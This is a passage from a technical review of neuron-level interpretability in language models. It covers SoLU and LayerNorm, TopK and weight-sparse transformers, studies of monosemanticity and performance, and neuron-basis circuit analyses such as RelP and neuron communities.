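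After SoLU, the vector for the strong feature is about seven times as long as the one for the shared feature. After LayerNorm, both have length 2, the square root of the number of neurons. The output matrix alone could not restore the shared feature in this way, because its weights are the same on every token, whereas LayerNorm divides by a different number for each token.

In the last row, the shared feature nearly vanishes. Neurons 1 and 2 differ from neuron 4 by only 0.03, compared with 2 when the shared feature is present alone. This matches Elhage and colleagues' hypothesis that SoLU models have two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons would dominate whenever they are present, and features spread over several neurons would have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active.

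Neuron 1 shows why this could mislead someone interpreting neurons. Before LayerNorm, its value is 3.79 for the strong feature and 0.37 for the shared one, so its top examples would all show the strong feature. After LayerNorm, the values are 1.73 and 1. Later layers receive only these rescaled values, but the raters in the human study judged neurons by their values before LayerNorm.

The denominator may also have affected which snippets the raters saw. It is larger when other neurons are strongly active, so a neuron's highest SoLU values tend to come from tokens on which other neurons are less active. These tokens could well be the clearest examples of whatever the neuron represents, although Elhage and colleagues didn't test this.

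Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by reading examples from a range of activation levels, before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, they had the strong impression that many more of the examples after LayerNorm did not fit the interpretation, especially among weak activations. One author then checked a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", mainly where the words describe body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. The check was informal, covered one neuron, and was not blinded, though Elhage and colleagues thought the effect was too striking to result from bias.

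Even if the effect is real, it has more than one explanation. When all the neurons have small activations on a token, LayerNorm enlarges them all, including any noise. Finding unrelated text among the rescaled activations therefore doesn't show that the model uses them to represent features. Removing those activations and measuring the change in predictions would test this more directly.

The recovery in performance is better evidence that the suppressed values matter, because the models improved once LayerNorm could bring them back. Elhage and colleagues call this the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of polysemanticity, but concede that it is circumstantial. LayerNorm might have helped simply by making training easier, which was their original reason for adding it.

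### Why strong activations were a poor target

Elhage and colleagues later added a caveat to their paper. They had hoped that a neuron with a single meaning when strongly active would usually have a single meaning in general. Further experiments made them doubt this, particularly for models designed, like SoLU models, to make strong activations interpretable. A SoLU model could score well by moving unrelated features to the weak end of each neuron's range. They concluded that the test was probably a poor guide for designing monosemantic models.

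Other researchers have nevertheless used SoLU models because their neurons seem easier to interpret. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used a six-layer SoLU model to test an automated way of describing neurons. The program takes text that strongly activates a neuron and trims it to the shortest passage that still produces at least half the original activation. It then finds which remaining tokens matter, tries likely substitutes for them, and builds a graph of the tokens that activate the neuron and the contexts in which they do so. The program produced graphs for all 18,432 of the model's MLP neurons in about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

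These graphs predicted when a neuron would fire on new text better than two simpler methods did. But the text used to build and test each graph came from the neuron's 20 most activating examples, and the neuron counted as firing only above half of its maximum activation. Like the human study, the test therefore doesn't examine the neuron's weaker activations.

Bricken and colleagues, a team at Anthropic that included some of the SoLU researchers, eventually gave up on architectural solutions and turned to sparse autoencoders. They had initially expected that a monosemantic model would be possible with a large loss in performance, and thought that even a model too weak for practical use would be valuable for research. They changed their minds because their networks with one active neuron at a time were still polysemantic, even though these had no weak activations where features could be hidden.

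### Joining GELU and SoLU models together

GELU and SoLU models can perform equally well and still represent text differently. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) compared them by model stitching. This method runs text through the early layers of one model, then a linear map, then the later layers of another model. The researchers train only the linear map. If both models represent the same information in similar ways, the combined model should predict text well.

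Brown and colleagues joined small GELU and SoLU models at the residual stream, using models with three layers (9.4 million parameters) and four layers (13 million). At every layer they tried, early SoLU layers followed by late GELU layers gave a higher prediction error than the reverse. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers, so that GELU representations contain more information useful for prediction.

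Some of the error might come from difficulty in training the linear map. To estimate how much, Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself. A perfect map would then leave the vector unchanged and cause no loss. SoLU models were easier to stitch to themselves than GELU models. Both mixed combinations did worse than a GELU model stitched to itself, so training difficulty can't explain all of the error.

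Much of the asymmetry might still arise because late SoLU layers are easier to connect to, whatever comes before them. That would help the combination that did better, early GELU layers followed by late SoLU layers, but not the one that did worse. The result is therefore compatible with SoLU reducing capacity but doesn't establish that it does. Stitching also compares whole vectors in the residual stream, so it doesn't directly measure how many meanings a neuron has. Brown and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to much larger models.

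### Assessments from 2026

Recent accounts differ in how much they credit SoLU with. Barez and colleagues say its main benefit is that more neurons are monosemantic. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) says only that SoLU increases the share of neurons that are interpretable at first glance, with little loss in performance, but can hide features. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because the human study examined only each neuron's strongest activations.

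SoLU has not become a standard choice. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes SoLU transformers as uncommon and considers this a limitation of Foote and colleagues' method. It also says the method fails to explain more complex neurons in the later layers of large models. The rarity of SoLU may matter less than it seems, because although Foote and colleagues tested only a SoLU model, their program works from a neuron's activations on text, which other models also provide.

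*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes MLP layers in which each unit combines two inputs by a logical rule, such as "A and B" or "A and not B". The rule is easy to read, but the inputs are mostly polysemantic directions, and only a small share of the units are directly readable. Like SoLU, this design makes one part of the computation easier to interpret without separating all the features that pass through it.

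Barez and colleagues infer from LayerNorm's effect that constraining one part of a network may leave the incentive for superposition intact, so the network can compress features elsewhere. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero, as in the small model that contained the speech-verb neuron. Their argument depends on LayerNorm having restored features the model uses, which Elhage and colleagues suspected but did not directly test.

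## Networks that allow only a few neurons to fire

SoLU weakens all but the strongest neurons, but the LayerNorm after it can enlarge the weak values again. A TopK layer sets them to exactly zero, so no later rescaling can restore them. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (*Sparse Transformer*, 2026) trained small language models with TopK layers and found that the neurons were much easier to describe than ordinary ones.

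### How a TopK layer works

The layer computes

y = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are the layer's input and output matrices. The layer works like an ordinary one up to the ReLU. TopK then keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so the output is a sum of at most K output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's value.

The table shows a hypothetical layer of six neurons with K = 2, and what GELU would do with the same pre-activations:

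| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 2.1 | −0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | −1.8 | 0.9 |
| With GELU | 2.06 | −0.14 | 1.17 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.73 |
| With ReLU | 2.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |
| With ReLU and TopK | 2.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six neurons affect the output with GELU, but only A and C do with TopK. Neuron F has a positive pre-activation but outputs zero because two other neurons have higher pre-activations. F would fire on a token where the others were all below 0.9. Whether a neuron fires therefore depends on the other neurons' pre-activations as well as its own.

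The hard limit also affects training. Only the neurons allowed to fire on a token receive a gradient from it, so a neuron that never fires is not trained. To reduce this problem, Korznikov and colleagues checked the network every 1,000 steps and gave new random weights to any neuron that had fired on fewer than five tokens in a million.

TopK limits how many neurons fire on each token (population sparsity) but not how often each neuron fires (lifetime sparsity). In the main network, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in a layer fire on each token, so a neuron fires on about one token in 1,024 on average. The rate varies widely between neurons. One that responds to "made sure" fires on 0.01% of tokens, and one that responds to the punctuation before a surprise fires on 0.45%.

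### How interpretable the neurons were

The 35 models have five layers each and a residual stream of 256 numbers. Korznikov and colleagues trained them on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. They tried seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and at each width they set K to 8, 16, 32 or 64 or set no limit.

To score a network, the researchers sampled 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description of the neuron. Using only that description, it then predicted which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

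| Network | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| No limit, same loss as the TopK network | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| No limit, same width as the TopK network | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| TopK with K = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The paper describes the TopK score as a 43% improvement over the network with the same loss. That understates the difference, because guessing alone would score 0.5. The TopK network's margin above 0.5 is about three and a half times as large as the other network's. Extra width explains only part of the gain, since the unrestricted network of equal width scored 0.2 lower than the TopK network. All 35 models used the same random seed, so the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs.

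The test gives little weight to weak activations because it draws active examples in proportion to their strength. Korznikov and colleagues also checked 20 random neurons at several levels of activation and concluded that each responds to a specific concept. One fires on planning verbs such as "discuss" and "brainstorm", and another on loud noises.

Their examples show that a neuron's description can still fit its strong activations better than its weak ones, as with many neurons in ordinary models. The neuron for punctuation before a surprise fires most strongly on the colon in "something they had never seen before:". At about half of its maximum, it fires on the word after the punctuation, such as "A" in "something strange! A giant, red mushroom". At about a tenth, it fires on words that don't fit the description, such as "that" in "she heard that" and "it" in "Lily didn't like it".

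Small groups of these neurons can reproduce individual predictions. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 neurons and setting all the others to zero preserved about 95% of that probability. For 15 of 16 prompts, no more than 50 neurons were needed to reach this level, with a median of 12. Such a group isn't always necessary for the prediction. In another prompt, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left about 90% of the word's probability, so other neurons must also support it.

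The chosen network was the sparsest one with few dead neurons, which the paper defines as neurons that fire on less than one token in a million. In that network, 3.5% of neurons were dead. In networks twice as wide, 22.9% were dead with K = 8 and 15.7% with K = 16.

### Why ordinary sparsity was not enough

The unrestricted networks use ReLU, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that training alone would make them sparse. Korznikov and colleagues plot activation rates but don't state these networks' rates in the text. In the ReLU language models discussed earlier, between 2.7% and 30% of neurons were active. If the unrestricted network with 8,192 neurons per layer has a rate in that range, roughly 220 to 2,450 of them fire on each token, compared with at most eight in the TopK network.

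The sparsity that ordinary training produces therefore did not make neurons easy to describe, at least in these models. It isn't clear whether the TopK network did better because fewer neurons fired or because neurons competed during training. Scores for K = 16, 32 and 64 would help, but the paper reports scores only for K = 8.

*Self-Ablating Transformers* provides some evidence that competition between units makes neurons more specialised. Its models, also trained on TinyStories, use a rule during training that lets only the k strongest units stay active. Their neurons did become more specialised, but overall sparsity went down, so neurons can evidently specialise without firing less often overall.

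Limiting activity after training has a weaker effect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applies top-k selection to the gated layers of existing models and treats each neuron's positive and negative values as separate units. The neurons remained polysemantic over broad ranges of activation, but their top activations could be as monosemantic as those of a transcoder, a separate network that learns to imitate an MLP layer using many rarely active units. We would expect this if selection removes weak responses without changing what the neuron's input weights match. The transcoders were better at detecting fine-grained concepts, such as particular two-word combinations.

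### The cost of the limit

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 models:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

Here M is the width multiplier, or the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. A lower K raises the loss, and a larger M lowers it. To keep the loss constant when K changes from K₁ to K₂, the width has to change by

M₂/M₁ = (K₁/K₂)^(0.015/0.038)

Cutting K from 64 to 8 therefore requires 8^0.395 ≈ 2.3 times the width. Without the extra width, the cut would raise the loss by about 3.2%. Using the ends of the exponents' 95% confidence intervals gives a range of 1.9 to 3.0 times the width.

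The formula fits the overall pattern well (R² = 0.944), but it is less useful for comparing particular models. For the main network, it predicts a loss of 1.441, but the actual loss was 1.466. This 1.7% error is as large as the predicted effect of changing K by a factor of three.

The figure of 2.3 also compares one restricted network with another. The overhead is higher relative to a network with no limit on how many neurons can fire. The main TopK network needed 8,192 neurons per layer to reach about the same loss as an unrestricted network with 1,024, so its MLP layers have eight times as many weights.

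Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models already expand their MLP layers by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. These models divide a layer into many subnetworks and use only a few of them on each token. A plain TopK layer saves less because it has to compute every neuron's pre-activation to find the largest ones. The researchers suggest training a larger TopK model, since a small five-layer model trained on children's stories offers little chance to study abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

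### Compressing a sparse layer into a dense one

In a TopK network, researchers know exactly which output vectors a layer adds on each token, so they can test other interpretability methods against a known answer. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer's output, giving it the correct dictionary size and number of active items. For each neuron's output vector, they found the most similar item in the dictionary. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was only 0.465, so the autoencoder recovered the layer's actual parts only roughly, even under these favourable conditions. A transcoder that learned to predict the layer's output from its input reached 0.709.

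They also used the middle layer to study how neurons become polysemantic. This layer, which has 8,192 neurons, served as the teacher for a student layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could fire. Given the same inputs, the student learned to match the teacher's outputs closely, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

For each teacher neuron, the researchers took the tokens on which it fired and averaged each student neuron's activity over those tokens. They then scaled the averages to add up to 1. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Doing the reverse, they found that about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of each student neuron's total. The four teacher neurons most strongly linked to one student neuron fired on "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each helped predict a different kind of word.

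Most of the difference between 20 and 150 comes from the layer sizes. If each of the 8,192 teacher neurons links to 20 student neurons, each of the 1,024 student neurons has 160 links on average. The more informative result is that 20 of the 1,024 student neurons covered most of a teacher neuron's total, a concentration that a randomised comparison didn't produce.

The figure of 150 is also based on which neurons are active together, not on how many meanings a neuron has, so it can include teacher neurons that merely tend to fire alongside the ones that matter. The weights provide more direct evidence. If a student neuron combines several teacher neurons, its weight vectors should resemble a weighted average of theirs. The cosine similarity with this average was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

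In toy models, features that rarely occur together tended to share neurons. Korznikov and colleagues report the opposite pattern, in which teacher neurons that often fire together use more similar sets of student neurons. This result is hard to interpret because, under their method, two teacher neurons that always fired on the same tokens would get identical averages, whatever the student had learned.

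The experiment shows that a narrower layer can imitate a sparse one by mixing its neurons. But the student copied a finished layer and never learned to predict text, so this doesn't establish that ordinary language models acquire polysemantic neurons in the same way.

### Limiting connections instead of activity

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead limit the connections between neurons. They trained their models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The models also limit activity, but only mildly, with one in four activations nonzero. The MLP neurons use GELU.

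A neuron with few connections can affect only a few parts of the model, which should make its role easier to trace. To test this, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could perform it while all the others were fixed at their average values. In the sparsely connected models, these sets had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

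The part of the model that closes strings uses two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the string. The neurons and the parts of the attention head involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses nine of them.

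When the researchers examined all of the training data, not just the task, some components had a single meaning and others didn't, so having few connections doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons either. For a fixed total size, making weights sparser also reduced performance, although larger models improved both performance and interpretability. Gao and colleagues describe the models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and have not yet scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

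Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked whether each surviving weight is interpretable on its own. They removed a weight and found the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a rule describing those passages, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". They counted the rule as good if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it only everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the text, so that a rule covering everything would not pass.

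| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | Reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. The speech-verb neuron comes from the sparse one. The gap between the two models widens as the test gets stricter, because many of the rules for the dense model's weights described patterns that occurred only by chance in the original sample.

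Part of the remaining gap may arise because individual weights matter more in the sparse models. Removing one weight from a sparse model often changed the loss measurably, and about a quarter of these influential weights passed the strictest test. The dense models had very few weights that influential. A weight with a tiny effect is hard to describe reliably, even if it belongs to a larger pattern that makes sense. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strictest test.

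### Neurons without an activation function

GELU, ReLU and TopK all apply a nonlinear function to a neuron's own value. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, removes this step. A separate gating network scores a large pool of neurons and picks eight in each of several parallel channels. For one channel, the output is

y = Σ gᵢ (wᵢ · x) vᵢ, summed over the eight chosen neurons

Here gᵢ is the score that the gating network assigns to neuron i. The neuron's own response, wᵢ · x, is linear, so for a fixed selection of neurons and fixed scores, the sum is equivalent to multiplying x by a single matrix.

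Adding an activation function made the model worse. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity was 18.2 without one, 20.8 with GELU, 20.6 with SiLU and 21.1 with ReLU. When Schug compared designs at equal computation, the linear neurons were competitive with GELU, SwiGLU and mixture-of-experts layers. Training times can still differ at equal computation, because current chips are much better suited to dense layers.

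To study interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer version on TinyStories and compared the sets of neurons that the gating network chose for different tokens. Similar words often used similar sets. The closest matches for "dog" in a new sentence included other animals, and names used sets similar to those for pronouns. The closest matches for "wore" were distant and had no obvious connection in meaning.

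Schug also tested whether the sets affect what the model recalls. In prompts such as "The turtle was", he replaced the gating scores with those from a prompt about a different noun. This moved the prediction moderately towards the other noun's adjective, and swapping the scores at the noun had a stronger effect than swapping them at the last word.

These results weaken the claim that neurons need a function like GELU to be interpretable. The argument for interpreting neurons individually is that the architecture treats each one separately, and here the gating network does that by selecting only some of them. If it always used every neuron with fixed scores, the layer would reduce to one matrix, and many different sets of neurons could produce the same result. Some nonlinear step is therefore still necessary, but selection can provide it. In practice, selection also supplies the nonlinearity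 in a TopK layer, because the eight largest of 8,192 pre-activations will usually be positive and ReLU will leave them unchanged.

However, Schug interpreted sets of neurons and did not test whether each neuron has only one meaning. The same neuron could belong to the sets for animals, names and punctuation, as in the four-neuron example, where pairs of neurons identified features that no single neuron could.

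### Do monosemantic neurons help or harm performance?

Researchers disagree about whether monosemantic neurons are good for a model. In *Learning from Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. When they turned off neurons that responded to French in Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on French text rose sharply in the smallest model and much less in larger ones. But a large model may have several monosemantic neurons for French, so that losing one matters less.

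To discourage monosemantic neurons during training, Wang and colleagues needed a quick way to find them. They used

score = (z − mean of z)² / variance of z

where z is the neuron's current value. The score is high when a neuron is far from its usual value, which happens when it fires rarely and strongly.

This score measures how rarely a neuron fires, not how many meanings it has. Suppose one neuron outputs 1 on Korean text, recipes and chess moves, which each make up 1% of inputs and never occur together. Another outputs 1 on a single feature that occurs in 3% of inputs. Both output 0 otherwise, so both score about 32 when they fire, and a method that penalises high scores would treat them alike.

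In *Learning Towards Emergence*, Wang, Di and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to pretraining. They first checked the score on neurons that probes had linked to a specific feature, such as Python code. These neurons scored higher on text containing their feature than on other text, and higher than random neurons. This check shows that the score detects strong responses to one feature, but not whether polysemantic neurons also score highly.

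They then trained Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, penalising the highest-scoring 2% of units in two middle layers. In the largest model, accuracy without worked examples rose from 22.5% to 23.0% on hard science questions, from 67.7% to 68.0% on physical common sense, and from 79.1% to 81.5% on easier science questions. The relative gain averaged 1.9% over the three tests, compared with 0.8% for ordinary dropout. In the 410-million-parameter model, dropout did as well on this measure.

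These gains are small, and the main results have no error bars. Training also stopped after 10% of the usual number of steps. The penalty applied to the output of whole transformer blocks, whose coordinates are not MLP neurons. The results are therefore weak evidence that monosemantic neurons harm a language model.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue the opposite in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*. They estimated monosemanticity from neurons' input weights and biases and found no consistent relationship with model size. In the Pythia family, for example, the 410-million-parameter model scored higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

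Yan and colleagues found a clearer pattern within models. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour responses that people prefer, raised their estimate in the early layers of GPT-2 models. In Llama 2, it made the activations for different inputs less alike. They then added a term to DPO designed to strengthen this effect. On a test of avoiding toxic text, with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the success rate rose from 44% to 56% in the Llama 2 base model and from 30% to 43% in its chat version. In Llama 3 it rose only from 56% to 57%.

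Their measure has a different weakness. Cosine similarity between two activation vectors stays the same if we rotate both, but a rotation can turn monosemantic neurons into polysemantic ones, so making activations less alike doesn't necessarily give neurons clearer meanings. For the Llama models, they also measured the up-projection alone, before the gate silences any neurons. Compared with DPO alone, an ordinary L1 penalty on activity improved the Llama 2 base model on all three of their tests but worsened the chat version on all three.

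Neither side isolated the effect of giving neurons a single meaning. The TopK experiments did hold the architecture, data and width fixed, and a tighter limit on active neurons consistently raised the loss. But the loss rose because fewer neurons could contribute at once, and it would have risen even if every neuron had stayed polysemantic.

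## Tracing a model's behaviour through individual neurons

Researchers can start from a behaviour, such as choosing "are" after a plural noun, and look for the neurons that produce it, instead of starting from a neuron and asking what makes it fire. If only a few neurons affect the output on a given task, the model is causally sparse on that task. Those neurons may still fire often or have several meanings.

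Suppose a model has to continue "The parent" with "is" and "The parents" with "are". The table shows three invented neurons. Each one adds its value, multiplied by a fixed weight, to the model's preference for "are" over "is".

| Neuron | Fires on | Responds to | Value after "The parent" | Value after "The parents" | Weight | Change in preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% of tokens | plural nouns, legal text, digits | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2 | +3 |
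| Q | 0.1% of tokens | chess moves | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| R | all tokens | nothing specific | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Only neuron P makes the model treat the two sentences differently, although it fires often and has several unrelated meanings. Neuron Q fires rarely and has one meaning, but it has no effect here. If nearly all of the model's neurons had no effect, like Q and R, the model would be causally sparse on this task.

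### Circuits for subject–verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons like P in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons. They used sentence openings built from four templates. The simplest is "The parents", and a harder one is "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Each opening is paired with a copy whose subject is switched between singular and plural. The model's score is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Logits are the raw numbers that a model converts into probabilities.

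A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task. To test one, Arora and colleagues replaced the value of every neuron outside the circuit with that neuron's average over a dataset, a method called mean ablation. They left the attention layers running. Neuron R would keep its value of 3 under this method. Setting it to zero would lower the preference for "are" by 3 after both openings, even though R carries no information about the subject. Mean ablation therefore finds the neurons whose values have to change between sentences.

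Two measures compare the model's average score m under different interventions:

faithfulness = [m(only the circuit intact) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

completeness = [m(only the circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)] / [m(full model) − m(all ablated)]

Suppose the full model scores 5 and the model with every neuron ablated scores 1. If the circuit alone scores 4.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model scores 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, the circuit's completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Despite the name, its completeness is 0, because the neurons outside it can't do the task.

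For each template, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and tested them on 40 new pairs. At a similar level of performance, circuits made of post-activation values were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. With the best ranking method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is at most about 0.04% of the model's neurons, because a neuron is counted once for each word at which the circuit uses it.

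Arora and colleagues attribute the hundredfold difference to the privileged basis of the hidden vector. A single neuron can slightly change thousands of output coordinates, so a circuit may need many of those coordinates to preserve that neuron's effect. Earlier circuit studies had compared sparse autoencoders against these output coordinates, which made neurons look much less useful than they are.

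### How RelP ranks neurons

Ablating each neuron would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. The usual estimate multiplies the difference in a neuron's value between the two sentences by the slope of the score with respect to that value. For neuron P this gives 1.5 × 2 = 3. In a real model, the slope changes between the two sentences. Integrated gradients, an older method, accounts for this by averaging the slope over several intermediate values (ten in these experiments), each of which requires a separate backward pass through the model.

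Arora and colleagues instead used relevance patching (RelP), which needs only one backward pass. It calculates slopes in a simplified copy of the model that holds some quantities fixed at their values for the current input. These are the attention weights, the divisors in the normalisation layers and the sigmoid inside SiLU. For a gate pre-activation g,

SiLU(g) = g · sigmoid(g) ≈ c · g, with c held at the current value of sigmoid(g)

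At g = 3, c is 0.953, so RelP replaces the activation function with a straight line of slope 0.953. The line gives the correct output at g = 3, but SiLU's true slope there is 1.09. The difference matters more at the bottom of SiLU's dip, near g = −1.28. The true slope there is zero, so an ordinary gradient would attribute none of the neuron's value to the gate, whereas RelP uses a slope of 0.22.

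Fixing the sigmoid makes the activation function linear, but the gated neuron is still nonlinear. Its value is c · g · u, where c is the fixed sigmoid value, g is the gate projection and u is the up-projection, and both g and u depend on the layer's input. If g = 3 and u = 2, c is about 0.95 and the neuron's value is 5.7. Multiplying g and u by their gradients gives each a share of 5.7, which adds up to twice the neuron's value. RelP therefore halves the gradient wherever two input-dependent quantities are multiplied, so that the shares add up to the correct total.

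These approximations affect only the ranking. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model, so a bad approximation would have made the circuits worse but would not have inflated their scores.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Most of the improvement over earlier work came from the choice of basis. Arora and colleagues got the hundredfold reduction with integrated gradients, before they introduced RelP. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, and RelP closed that gap. They don't give a single figure for RelP's share of the gain. On another benchmark, which ranks larger components such as attention heads, RelP's average error was 0.08, the same as the best existing gradient method. Its advantage may therefore be limited to smaller units such as neurons.

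The autoencoders in this comparison came from a public collection trained on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers counted the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a unit of the circuit if it was influential enough, so a circuit made of autoencoder features can include a part with no interpretation. Using neurons introduces no such error and requires no extra training.

However, the comparison measures how many units a circuit needs, not how easily a person can understand them. Bricken and colleagues examined what each unit responded to in their 2023 study, and their results favoured learned features by a wide margin. Both results can be true if an agreement circuit needs about as many neurons as features but its neurons are harder to describe.

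Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Gemma 2, whose gated layers use GELU. In the 2-billion-parameter model, neuron circuits were again about 100 times smaller than output circuits, and the neuron circuits performed similarly to autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The 9-billion-parameter model gave consistent results, so the finding isn't specific to Llama or to SiLU.

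### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement depends mainly on one property of the subject. To study a task with an intermediate step, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model presumably has to identify the state as Texas before it can answer "Austin".

For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoders that span several layers to find the same six groups in one of Anthropic's Claude models.

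Arora and colleagues then multiplied the values of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of the 50 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions are good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step. They are weaker evidence that the whole circuit is readable, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left out the other 234. Even the chosen neurons don't match their group names exactly. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is described as responding to words ending in "un".

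### Searching for groups of neurons without choosing a task

In both experiments, the researchers chose the task first. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, instead looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter together, and only then asked what they do. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on about ten million passages of educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each passage, they scored a neuron with post-activation value h by

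|h · ∂ log p / ∂h|

where p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. They recorded the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers and linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A standard clustering algorithm then divided this network into groups, which they call communities, at six levels of detail.

The researchers tested the communities on another ten million passages. They measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A community explained a prediction within a set of layers if it passed three tests:

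- Setting the community's neurons to zero changed the prediction substantially (a divergence of at least 0.7).
- Setting every other neuron in those layers to zero, apart from a few that are almost always important, changed it little (at most 0.2).
- Setting the community to zero as well changed it substantially (at least 0.7).

Without the third test, any group of neurons could pass the second in layers that hardly affect the prediction.

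One community of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On 8,000 random passages ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four neurons that are almost always important, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053.

The six neurons can partly replace one another. In a test on 100 passages, with the rest of the six layers already silenced, removing any one of them, even the most influential, hardly changed the prediction. Keeping only the most influential one recovered most of the effect. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters. Other communities depend heavily on one neuron. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

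Communities of at most 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of the test passages, and of at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Some of these successes would occur by chance. In a smaller comparison, the real communities covered 9.94% of passages, and groups made by shuffling neurons between communities covered 2.91%. Shilov and colleagues warn that their method may miss many groups, partly because it examines only the last token of each passage, so these figures don't set an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons.

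They also tried choosing neurons by the size of their activations, without gradients. Communities built this way covered at most 2.74% of passages, slightly less than the shuffled groups. The size of a neuron's activation was therefore a poor guide to its importance for the prediction, as with neuron R.

### What the neurons' descriptions reveal

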